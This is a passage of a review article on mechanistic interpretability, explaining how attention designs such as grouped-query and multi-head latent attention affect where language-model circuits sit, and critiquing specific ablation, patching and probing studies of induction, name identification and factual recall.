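# How architectural choices shape where functions live inside a language model

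## How researchers find where a model does something

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out how these networks get from input to output. Many of its results are about where a model does something, such as which attention heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence or which layers retrieve a fact. Some of the most studied of these locations are in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019.

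A function that researchers found in certain attention heads of one model may not be in the same place in a newer model that arranges its heads differently or has hardly any. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the term universality for the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models. A feature is a recognisable property of the input that a model's internal values encode, and a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a behaviour. If circuits are universal, findings from small models transfer to large ones that nobody has examined; otherwise, every new model needs its own investigation.

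Even within one design, the same procedure can run in different components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work that tracked circuits in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed stable and tended to recur in models of other sizes.

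### The standard transformer

The classic results come from the transformer with multi-head attention. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the description of it that circuit research has since adopted. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds its output to it:

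h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its feed-forward layer. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and turns them into weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted sum of the values, so it copies most from the positions whose keys match the query best. In multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on each position separately.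 It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

Layers run in order, but every component adds to the same stream, so a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 directly. Researchers therefore locate a function by layer number and component, which can be a head, a feed-forward layer or, at a finer scale, a single neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

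### What newer models change

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head, instead of each having its own. This saves memory on long texts.

A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) measured five such models in *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations*. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token.

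A state space layer compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state, which it updates at every token, instead of storing a list of past keys and values. In Mamba, the best-known family, the current token helps determine what the state keeps and what is added to it.

A hybrid model mixes attention layers with recurrent or state space layers. In *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) distinguish hybrids that stack the two kinds of layer in series from those that run them side by side and combine the outputs.

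The table shows eight of the eleven leading open-weight models that *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared as of September 22, 2026. In the table, multi-head latent attention rebuilds all heads' keys and values from one compressed vector per token, and sparse attention limits each query to some of the earlier tokens. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are recurrent layers.

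| Model | Released | Layers that carry context | Parameters (active per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | September 2026 | Grouped-query attention throughout | 375B (23B) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | Grouped-query attention: 60 layers over a nearby window, 10 over the whole text | 1.02T (42B) |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Sparse attention built on multi-head latent attention | 744B (40B) |
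| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | August 2026 | Two kinds of compressed attention in different layers | 1.6T (49B) |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | Hybrid: three Gated DeltaNet layers to one of grouped-query attention | 2.4T (95B) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Hybrid: same pattern | 27B (all) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hybrid: three Kimi Delta Attention layers to one of multi-head latent attention | 2.8T (104B) |
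| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 3 layers of full attention, 57 of sparse attention | 428B (23B) |

Every model in the comparison except Qwen3.8-27B uses a small part of its parameters on each token, the usual sign of a mixture-of-experts design. Nemotron 3, from December 2025, includes Mamba layers. All eleven models keep some attention layers, in which a query can reach individual earlier tokens. But the original form, plain multi-head attention, has nearly disappeared. In the longer inventory that Tan and colleagues compiled, the last release to use it is Gemma 1, from March 2024, and only at some sizes.

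### Ablation, patching and probing

In ablation, researchers remove a component's output and measure what the model can no longer do. To remove the output, they may set it to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or replace it with its value on another input, and the choice can reverse the conclusion.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small Qwen model ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked out 12 neurons. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the answer did not change, because those values hardly differ between questions. Zeroing the neurons removed a nearly constant signal that later layers depend on, and the experiment gives no evidence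 that they encode a specific capital such as Paris.

Activation patching avoids this problem by changing one fact and keeping the rest the same. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the method as three runs of the model. For the prompt "The capital of France is", they would go as follows.

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its internal values. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Italy is". It answers "Rome".
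3. Run the Italy prompt again, but at one place, say the residual stream at the word "Italy" after layer 5, overwrite the value with the one saved at "France". Let the later layers compute as usual.

Researchers then compare the logits. Suppose the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome is +4 in the France run, −4 in the Italy run and +2 in the patched run. The patch has moved the difference by 6 out of a possible 8, or 75%, so the value at that place carries much of what separates the two prompts. Researchers repeat this for every layer and position. If patches at the country's name work up to some layer, and patches at the final word work only from that layer on, attention has moved the information from the name to the final word at about that depth.

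Activation patching results always concern the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that changing the landmark shows where the model handles the landmark, changing the language shows where it handles the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" shows where it selects the attribute. The method does not detect a component that does the same thing in both runs, such as one that makes the answer a place name.

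Testing every component directly takes a separate run for each one, so researchers working at scale estimate the effects from gradients. Li and Subramani used two such estimation methods on the same tasks and models, and the resulting circuits shared on average only 23% of their combined heads and feed-forward layers. When they used just one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. If a comparison between architectures also changes the method, a difference it finds could easily come from the method.

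Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal values without changing them, such as whether the country in the prompt lies in Europe. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by the claims they support. A successful probe shows an association between internal values and a property, while ablation and patching show how an intervention affects the output on the prompts tested.

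### Three test tasks

Three small tasks recur throughout this literature, because each has a clear right answer and a short prompt.

Induction means completing a repeated pattern, so that after A B … A the model produces B. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with a text in which the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", begins a second time. One attention head, called a previous-token head, records at "urs" that the preceding token is "D". At the second "D", another head, called an induction head, finds that record and raises the probability of "urs". This works even on sequences that weren't in the training data, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that such heads also contribute to learning from context more generally.

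In the indirect object identification task, a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers count the model as correct when it gives Mary a higher probability than John, or they measure the gap between the two logits. In GPT-2 small, S-Inhibition heads reduce how much later heads, called Name Movers, attend to the repeated name. The Name Movers then copy the other name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a finding that, even for this one task, different sentence templates yield systematically different circuits.

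Factual recall draws on the weights, since the prompt "The Colosseum is in" doesn't include the answer, "Rome". The other two tasks require the model to retrieve something from earlier in the text. Replacing attention most directly affects that retrieval, while splitting up the feed-forward layers may matter more for recall.

### Four tests of location

A researcher who says that a behaviour is located in a set of components makes up to four separate claims, and the set can pass a test of one claim but fail a test of another.

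*Necessity* means that removing the set destroys the behaviour. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in three models while the models predicted artificial sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the 3-billion model lost most of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. A weak effect is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate for the ones removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when the Name Mover heads are removed, and cite a study in which such compensation made up for about 70% of the loss. With that much compensation, an important head can appear to contribute less than a third of what it does.

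*Sufficiency* means that restoring the set brings the behaviour back. In the example above, putting France's values into the Italy run tests sufficiency, and putting Italy's values into the France run tests necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show why the two tests give different results. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Corrupting either one makes the answer fail, so both are necessary. Restoring only the neuron's output brings the answer back, because that output already contains the head's contribution. Restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Late components therefore pass sufficiency tests fairly easily. The pattern reverses when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, because restoring one is enough to bring the behaviour back, while removing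 only one has no visible effect.

*Specificity* means that comparable components do not have the same effect. Researchers usually compare against random components of the same kind and number. Li and Subramani also compared each task's circuit with the circuit for a different task, which is a harder test. They studied five models and six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. Ablating circuits made of heads and feed-forward layers mostly had a larger effect than ablating random components, but the circuits failed the harder test. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit when the circuits were found with one method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward layers.

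Circuits of single neurons were far more specific to each task, but they changed greatly from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6% for attention heads and feed-forward layers. Circuits of these larger components were therefore more stable, but many tasks shared them. An expert is larger than a neuron and smaller than these components, which is one reason to ask whether it makes a better unit.

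*Uniqueness* means that no separate set of components can do the same task, and it is the hardest test for a circuit to pass. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification when all connections outside the circuit are set to zero. They penalised each new search for reusing connections already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500, both scored 100%. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit.

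Each circuit also looked necessary, because removing its connections left the rest of the model scoring about 46%, close to guessing between two names. This is surprising, since the rest still contained nearly all of the other circuit. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the remaining parts of the model interfere once the removal upsets their balance. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which are mostly inactive until the primary heads are removed. The experiment more firmly supports the weaker claim that each circuit is able to do the task. A search through that many connections can find such a circuit without showing that the intact model relies on it, although the other main search methods also found multiple circuits.

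Yavuz reached a similar result in models that were otherwise left intact, using two-step riddles such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. Patching 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question, about the main character, usually switched the answer to Simba. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tried them all. Among the riddles where patching all 12 switched the answer, 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each switch it. Model family may not explain these differences, because such disjoint subsets were more common where the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, and each model could solve a different set of riddles.

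Researchers who change one component at a time also assume that its effect stays the same when other components change. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard patching measure mixes a component's own effect with its interactions, so it misses some members of the GPT-2 name circuit and overstates the importance of others. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) tests one link in the same circuit directly, by changing an S-Inhibition head and measuring a Name Mover's effect again with its output held fixed. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. The two findings are compatible because one stable link doesn't show that the rest of the circuit is stable, so researchers have to check each link by changing both components together.

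### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can find information in a place where the model doesn't use it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the last one still open. Probes could read from the residual stream how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart matching brackets were. Deleting the directions that carried this information had almost no effect. Cutting the single attention link from the closing position to the matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. Consistent with this, patching restored none of the model's performance before the second layer's attention and all of it afterward.

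When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the nesting and distance signals do help compute where the attention goes, so calling them unused would be too strong. The models were also tiny, with one head per layer, and the task rewards looking up a single token.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides similar evidence from a language model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites internal values as a combination of a few features at a time, to break down a probe that separates true statements from false ones. It then removed some of the resulting features from the model. Removing features chosen for both their closeness to the probe's direction and how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for closeness alone.

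Probes can also miss positions that affect a model's answer. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer positions where patching changed the answer even though a probe recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' positions, but patching those positions no longer had an effect.

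## Attention heads that share keys and values

In multi-head attention, head i combines its own queries Q, keys K and values V into the output

headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ Kᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

Here d is the length of each key. In grouped-query attention, a layer with h query heads has only n KV heads, and each KV head serves r = h/n neighbouring query heads:

headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g is i/r rounded down

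If each group of r = 6 query heads shares one KV head, query heads 0 to 5 use KV head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 use KV head 1. *GQA* (2023) introduced this design, which ranges from multi-query attention, with a single group, to multi-head attention, with as many groups as query heads. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, and sharing makes this cache r times smaller. *PeekKV* (2026) lists Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use this design.

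### What counts as one head

Query heads in a group remain separate in important ways. As *PeekKV* points out, the attention layer's output is still an exact sum with one term per query head:

a = Σᵢ Wᵢ headᵢ

Wᵢ is the block of the output matrix that belongs to head i. Two query heads in the same group can attend to different positions because their queries differ, and they can write different things to the residual stream because their output blocks differ. They share only the key at each position, which is matched against their queries, and the value, which they copy.

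A researcher can therefore remove "a head" in two ways. Deleting one term of the sum removes a single query head and leaves its neighbours intact, while setting V_g to zero removes a KV head and all r terms that depend on it. Both are reasonable experiments, but the resulting counts are not comparable. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining a masked head as one KV head whose four query heads can attend to only part of the text.

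The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. For example, in *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested which heads need the whole text and which need only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. They gave each KV head an adjustable gate that blends the two kinds of attention, hid ten random passkeys in long documents, and trained the gates to preserve the model's internal values while a penalty pushed every gate towards the restricted kind. Llama-2-7B, a multi-head model, kept its accuracy on a long-text retrieval test with full attention in 25% of its heads. The grouped-query model, from the Llama 3 family, needed it in 50%.

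Retrieval uses 25% of the heads in Llama-2-7B, or 256 of 1,024. In Llama-3-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, it uses 50% of the key-value (KV) heads, or 128 of 256, and those serve 512 query heads. Retrieval in Llama-3-8B therefore uses half as many KV heads as in Llama-2-7B, but twice as many query heads.

### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, makes the most direct case that sharing keys and values changes where functions are located. Interpretability researchers commonly expect circuits to become harder to isolate as models grow. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), for example, found that larger models tend to have larger circuits.

 

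Venkatesh argues that attention design matters more than model size. The experiments compare three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention.

The three tasks are indirect object identification, induction on 200 sequences of random tokens, and factual recall on 493 facts with one-token answers. For indirect object identification, Venkatesh scored each head by how much removing it reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong names on 20 sentences, then removed heads one at a time, in order of score, until 80% of the gap was gone over 500 sentences. For induction, Venkatesh scored heads by how much they attend to the token that the model should copy, and measured damage by prediction loss. For factual recall, Venkatesh measured damage by accuracy and used two versions of the task, one with the facts that a given model knows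 and one with the facts that all three model sizes in its family know.

The table gives the number of removals that caused 80% damage.

| Model | Query heads per KV head | Names | Induction | Facts all sizes know | Facts this model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | No induction ability | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
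| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

In the two larger Qwen models, the name task and factual recall depend on layer 0, the first layer. Removing attention there cuts accuracy on facts by 97.2% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 92.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model, but by only 36.4% in the smallest Qwen model. In the smallest model, the most important head for facts is in layer 4, and the most important heads for names are in layer 23. Venkatesh describes this difference as a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

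The paper gives conflicting figures for how many heads must be removed from the smallest model to cause 80% damage to factual recall. The results table and a passage in the text give one, but another passage gives eight. Eight fits the rest of the evidence better. Removing all the heads in layers 0 and 4 together left this model with 12.7% accuracy, and Venkatesh's other numbers imply that it started at about 54%. The model therefore lost roughly 77% of its accuracy, so a single head is unlikely to have caused 80% damage. The correct number matters because two of the main claims conflict. If it is one, all three Qwen models are equally concentrated and only the location changes with size. If it is eight, concentration also jumps, but the smallest grouped-query model is less concentrated than the paper's summary suggests.

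Venkatesh's argument from these results has four steps:

1. Sharing keys and values creates a bottleneck, because several query heads depend on one KV head.
2. Functions therefore concentrate in a few heads.
3. Concentrated circuits are easier to understand, so large deployed models may be easier to study than researchers assume.
4. These circuits also stay in the same place when the inputs change, so monitoring tools that rely on them are more dependable.

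### Counting query heads instead of KV heads

The bottleneck follows from the formula if the experimenter removes a KV head. The paper does not link to its code, but several details indicate that Venkatesh did this in the Qwen models. Venkatesh refers to "value zeroing" and to removing KV head 1 at layer 0, and explains in the appendix that one such removal takes out a whole row of query heads.

For the name task in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five top-scoring heads are heads 6 through 10 of layer 0. With six query heads to a group, all five use KV head 1. The top five in each of the other two Qwen models are also consecutive heads from one group. Each list would look like this if its "head" scores all came from zeroing the same shared values.

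One removal in Qwen therefore probably disables six or seven query heads, while one removal in Pythia disables one. The next table converts the counts for the models of similar size. The Qwen figures are upper limits because a single query head in a group might account for the whole effect. Several of the six induction removals might also have targeted the same group.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
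|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2 | up to 6 | 3 | up to 7 |
| Induction | 22 | up to 36 | 28 | up to 42 |
| Facts all sizes know | 50 | up to 6 | 93 | up to 7 |
| Facts this model knows | 36 | up to 6 | 4 | up to 7 |

Grouped-query attention loses its advantage on the name task when removals are converted to query heads. The induction results no longer clearly favour it either, except perhaps in the smallest Qwen model, where two removals correspond to at most 14 query heads. The advantage on shared facts is too large for the conversion to explain. But on the facts that each model knows, Pythia-6.9B needs only four removals, so factual recall doesn't consistently favour Qwen.

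The claim that functions concentrate is about how many separate computations take part, so the query head is a better unit to count than the KV head. Removing the six query heads of the layer-0 group one at a time would show whether one of them carries the function or all six contribute. Counting KV heads is defensible if the aim is to switch off a behaviour with as few interventions as possible, because removing one KV head is one intervention.

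Venkatesh also used different prompts for the two model families on facts, the task with the largest remaining gap, giving the Pythia models sentences to complete and the Qwen models a question-and-answer format. The two families also differ in training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

### Whether sharing concentrates functions

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each query head in Qwen3-1.7B, another grouped-query model, contributes to finding a short piece of information in a long text. They replaced each head's output with its output from a prompt with a different answer, and recorded how much of the gap between the two answers disappeared. Only 29 of the 448 query heads accounted for 1% or more of the gap, and 407 accounted for less than 0.5%. Removing about the top 1% of heads reduced retrieval from nearly perfect to a small fraction, while removing the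 same number of randomly chosen heads did far less damage.

So a function can be concentrated in a grouped-query model even when researchers count query heads. But the heads involved are scattered over many layers, with no single bottleneck like the one in Venkatesh's results. The experiment also has no multi-head model for comparison, and Tan, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small fraction of heads performed most of a function in multi-head models too.

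Multi-head models can also have small induction circuits. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) identified induction heads by where they attend, then removed them as a group. In Pythia 1B, three heads accounted for 94% of the effect and six for all of it. Venkatesh needed 22 removals in the slightly larger Pythia-1.4B.

The difference may come from the measure. Xu counted how often the right token came first, which happened only 4% of the time in Pythia 1B before any removal. A token can lose first place long before its probability falls to chance, and Venkatesh's loss measure requires something closer to that larger fall. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found a similar dependence on the measure in 12 multi-head models. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads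 on how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. But accuracy on tasks taught by examples in the prompt depended mainly on function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task.

Grouped-query models also differ from one another. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as whether 1923 is greater than 1987. They patched head outputs at the last position between prompts with the two numbers swapped. In the four Qwen models, one or two heads stood out, and the answer became readable in the residual stream only after their layer. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the answer was already readable before the layer with the top-scoring head, and Bhardia and colleagues concluded that the computation was spread over many components. Llama 3 also shares keys and values, so sharing alone cannot produce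 the pattern in Qwen.

The Llama result is less clear than that conclusion suggests. Its top head scored 0.23 and the next 0.09, a wider gap than in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two scored 0.22 and 0.13. Gemma fits the description better, with three heads between 0.07 and 0.08.

### Whether layer 0 holds a circuit

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 6 of layer 0 is the top head for both names and facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks are heads 1 and 0 of layer 0, which share a KV head. The tasks have little in common, since one requires copying a name from the prompt and the other requires recalling a fact from the weights. A component that both need may be doing something more basic that every later layer relies on, such as combining neighbouring tokens. If so, removing it would damage almost everything the model does, so the damage would not identify a circuit for either task.

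The paper's controls cannot rule this out, because none of them removed another part of layer 0. For the name task, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage and sometimes helped. For facts, the control removals were in other layers and improved accuracy.

Middle-layer heads may also be too easy a comparison. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports that between 52% and 81% of all heads in three fully trained models were attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains. Layers 0 and 1 had no sinks at any point in training. A random middle-layer head is therefore quite likely to be a sink, unlike a head in layer 0. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses stricter controls, comparing the circuit first with random heads from the same layers and then with all the heads in those layers.

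For layer 0, it is unclear which removal produced the 97.2% and 92.8% losses. The text attributes them to removing the single most important KV head, but according to the table's caption, all attention heads in layer 0 were absent. Both could be true if the other KV heads contribute nothing, but the paper doesn't report the two removals separately.

Qwen2.5-1.5B provides some evidence against general damage. After the removal, its logit gap between the two names went from +1.37 to −1.03, so it favoured the wrong name, the one that appears twice. Some ability to use the names in the prompt must have survived. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the gap fell to +0.08, close to no preference.

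Bhardia and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5-7B and found that the most important head for comparing numbers was in layer 18. This need not contradict the layer-0 result. They patched the outputs of individual heads only at the last position, so they would miss an early head that acts at the positions of the numbers. They did find a weak connection to the layer-18 head from head 3 of layer 0, which uses the same KV head as Venkatesh's bottleneck.

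Measuring the model's loss on ordinary text without this KV head would show whether the damage is general. Zeroing removes both the information that varies with the prompt and any roughly constant signal. Replacing the head's values with their average, as Yin and Steinhardt did with head outputs, would show whether the model needs the varying information or only the constant signal.

### Whether concentrated circuits are easier to understand and monitor

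Later stages of analysis are easier when a function is concentrated in a few heads. Bhardia and colleagues traced connections between heads only in the Qwen models, because the method starts from a small set of important heads and they had no comparable set in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen2.5-3B, they followed the signal from a head in layer 20 to two heads in layer 24, and from there to neurons that favour "Yes" or "No".

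But finding a head is only part of explaining it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* includes a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on two-layer models that often had just one previous-token head and one induction head. The researchers replaced each head's attention scores with scores predicted from a simple description of the head. For the previous-token head, this recovered 99% of the performance lost when the head is removed. For the induction head, it recovered about 65%, and accounting for longer matching patterns added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

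A single head can also do several jobs, as *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found. The paper also found that induction heads which seemed redundant differed in how long a matching passage they needed. According to a 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, its earlier circuit diagrams showed heads carrying information between positions but not why the heads attended to those positions, and this often hid the central step. If one KV head in layer 0 serves both names and facts, counting heads may understate the number of mechanisms.

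For monitoring, Venkatesh relies on comparing the two sets of facts. The most important heads stayed the same in Qwen, but the top head moved from layer 12 to layer 23 in Pythia-1.4B and from layer 4 to layer 16 in Pythia-6.9B. However, the facts tested also changed much more for these two Pythia models. The 230 facts that all Qwen models know are 70% to 86% of what each one knows, while the 84 facts in the shared Pythia set are only 32% of what Pythia-1.4B knows and 24% of what Pythia-6.9B knows. In Pythia-160M, where the overlap is 92%, the number of removals was the same for both sets. At least part of the apparent stability of grouped-query attention could therefore come from testing Qwen twice on nearly the same questions.

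In other grouped-query results, the set of important heads changes somewhat. Tan, Chen and colleagues found that the important heads in Qwen3-1.7B overlapped strongly when the hidden item was a number, but less when it was a long random identifier.

A monitoring tool also needs a location that carries useful information. At layer 0, no attention has happened yet, so the value at each position depends only on the token there. Monitoring those values would add little to reading the text itself, however stable the location is. A bottleneck in a later layer would be more useful, because the model has done more of its computation by then.

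### Multi-head latent attention

Multi-head latent attention saves memory in a different way. DeepSeek introduced it in DeepSeek-V2, and each layer compresses the residual stream vector x at a position into one short vector c:

c = normalise(D x)

Every head then builds its own content key and its own value from c:

kᵢ = Aᵢ c and vᵢ = Bᵢ c

Each key also has a part that encodes position by rotation and is computed directly from x. The matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ differ between heads, so each head has its own keys and values, unlike heads within a group in grouped-query attention. But the keys and values of all heads still depend on the same compressed vector, c. Setting c to zero therefore removes the values of every head in the layer, whereas removing one head's output affects only that head.

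S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a model of this kind with 114 million parameters, 24 layers and eight heads per layer. It compresses 512 numbers into 128. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then measured where each of the 192 heads attends on 50 story passages. All five heads they classified as induction heads were in layer 12. The strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10.

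S and colleagues suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to work in the same layer, because their keys and values share a source. This explains how heads within a layer can coordinate, but not why other layers have none. Each layer has its own compressed vector, and the residual stream carries the previous-token information to all later layers. Ordinary multi-head attention also derives a layer's keys and values from a single source, the residual stream vector.

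The evidence for the heads themselves is fairly weak. The five heads gave only 19% to 25% of their attention to the positions that define induction, while the top previous-token heads gave about 95% of theirs to the previous token. Stories contain fewer exact repeats than the random sequences in Venkatesh's test, which may partly explain the low percentages. S and colleagues did not remove the five heads, so the experiment shows where they attend but does not test whether the model needs them.

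The same study used probes to compare the compressed vector with the full residual stream. At layer 12, probes on both were 95.5% accurate at detecting whether a token referred to a character. For position, divided into 16 ranges, accuracy was 21.7% from the compressed vector and 37.2% from the residual stream. The compressed vector clearly carries less about position than about content, but it still carries some, because 21.7% is more than three times the chance level of 6.25%. S and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that it keeps content and discards position.

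The comparison with multi-head attention is also uncontrolled, because S and colleagues did not train a multi-head model of the same size. They instead compare their result with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which found induction heads in several layers of other models trained on other data. They also trained the latent-attention model only once, so another random starting point might have put the heads in different layers. That model is about 2,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters.

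## Which layers recall facts

The best-known studies of factual recall, where the answer comes from the weights and not from the prompt, examined GPT-style models. They found that recall depends mostly on feed-forward layers processing the last token of the subject's name. Later experiments on Qwen models partly contradict this. Other experiments found recall at the same position in models that fill in masked words and in Mamba, which has no attention.

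### The classic result in GPT models

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is a form of activation patching that damages the prompt with noise instead of swapping in a different prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle", they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which removed most of the model's information about the subject. They then restored one value from the run without noise and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

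In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise reduced the average probability from 27.0% to 8.5% over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs 1.6. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so for these last two figures Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together, which means that even the original finding is about a broad band of layers.

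In a severing test, they also restored the residual stream at an early layer while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring early layers then no longer had its effect, which did not happen when they held the attention outputs instead. The restored vector evidently helps only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and measured what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, this share approached 50% in the upper layers. Cancelling the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive early layers reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling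 attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

At this stage the vector contains many attributes of the subject, and the one the prompt requires ranks only about 1,000th on average. Attention heads in the upper layers then select it. For 68% of the prompts, the model's eventual answer ranked first in the heads' output at the final position in at least one layer. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%.

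### Storage, retrieval and delivery

Researchers who say that a model keeps its facts in certain layers may mean any of three things.

- **Storage** concerns the weights. A fact is stored in the matrices that training changed so that the model would produce it.
- **Retrieval** concerns the computation. It happens at the layers and the token position where the subject's attributes enter the residual stream.
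- **Delivery** is the transfer of the chosen attribute to the final position, where the model predicts the answer.

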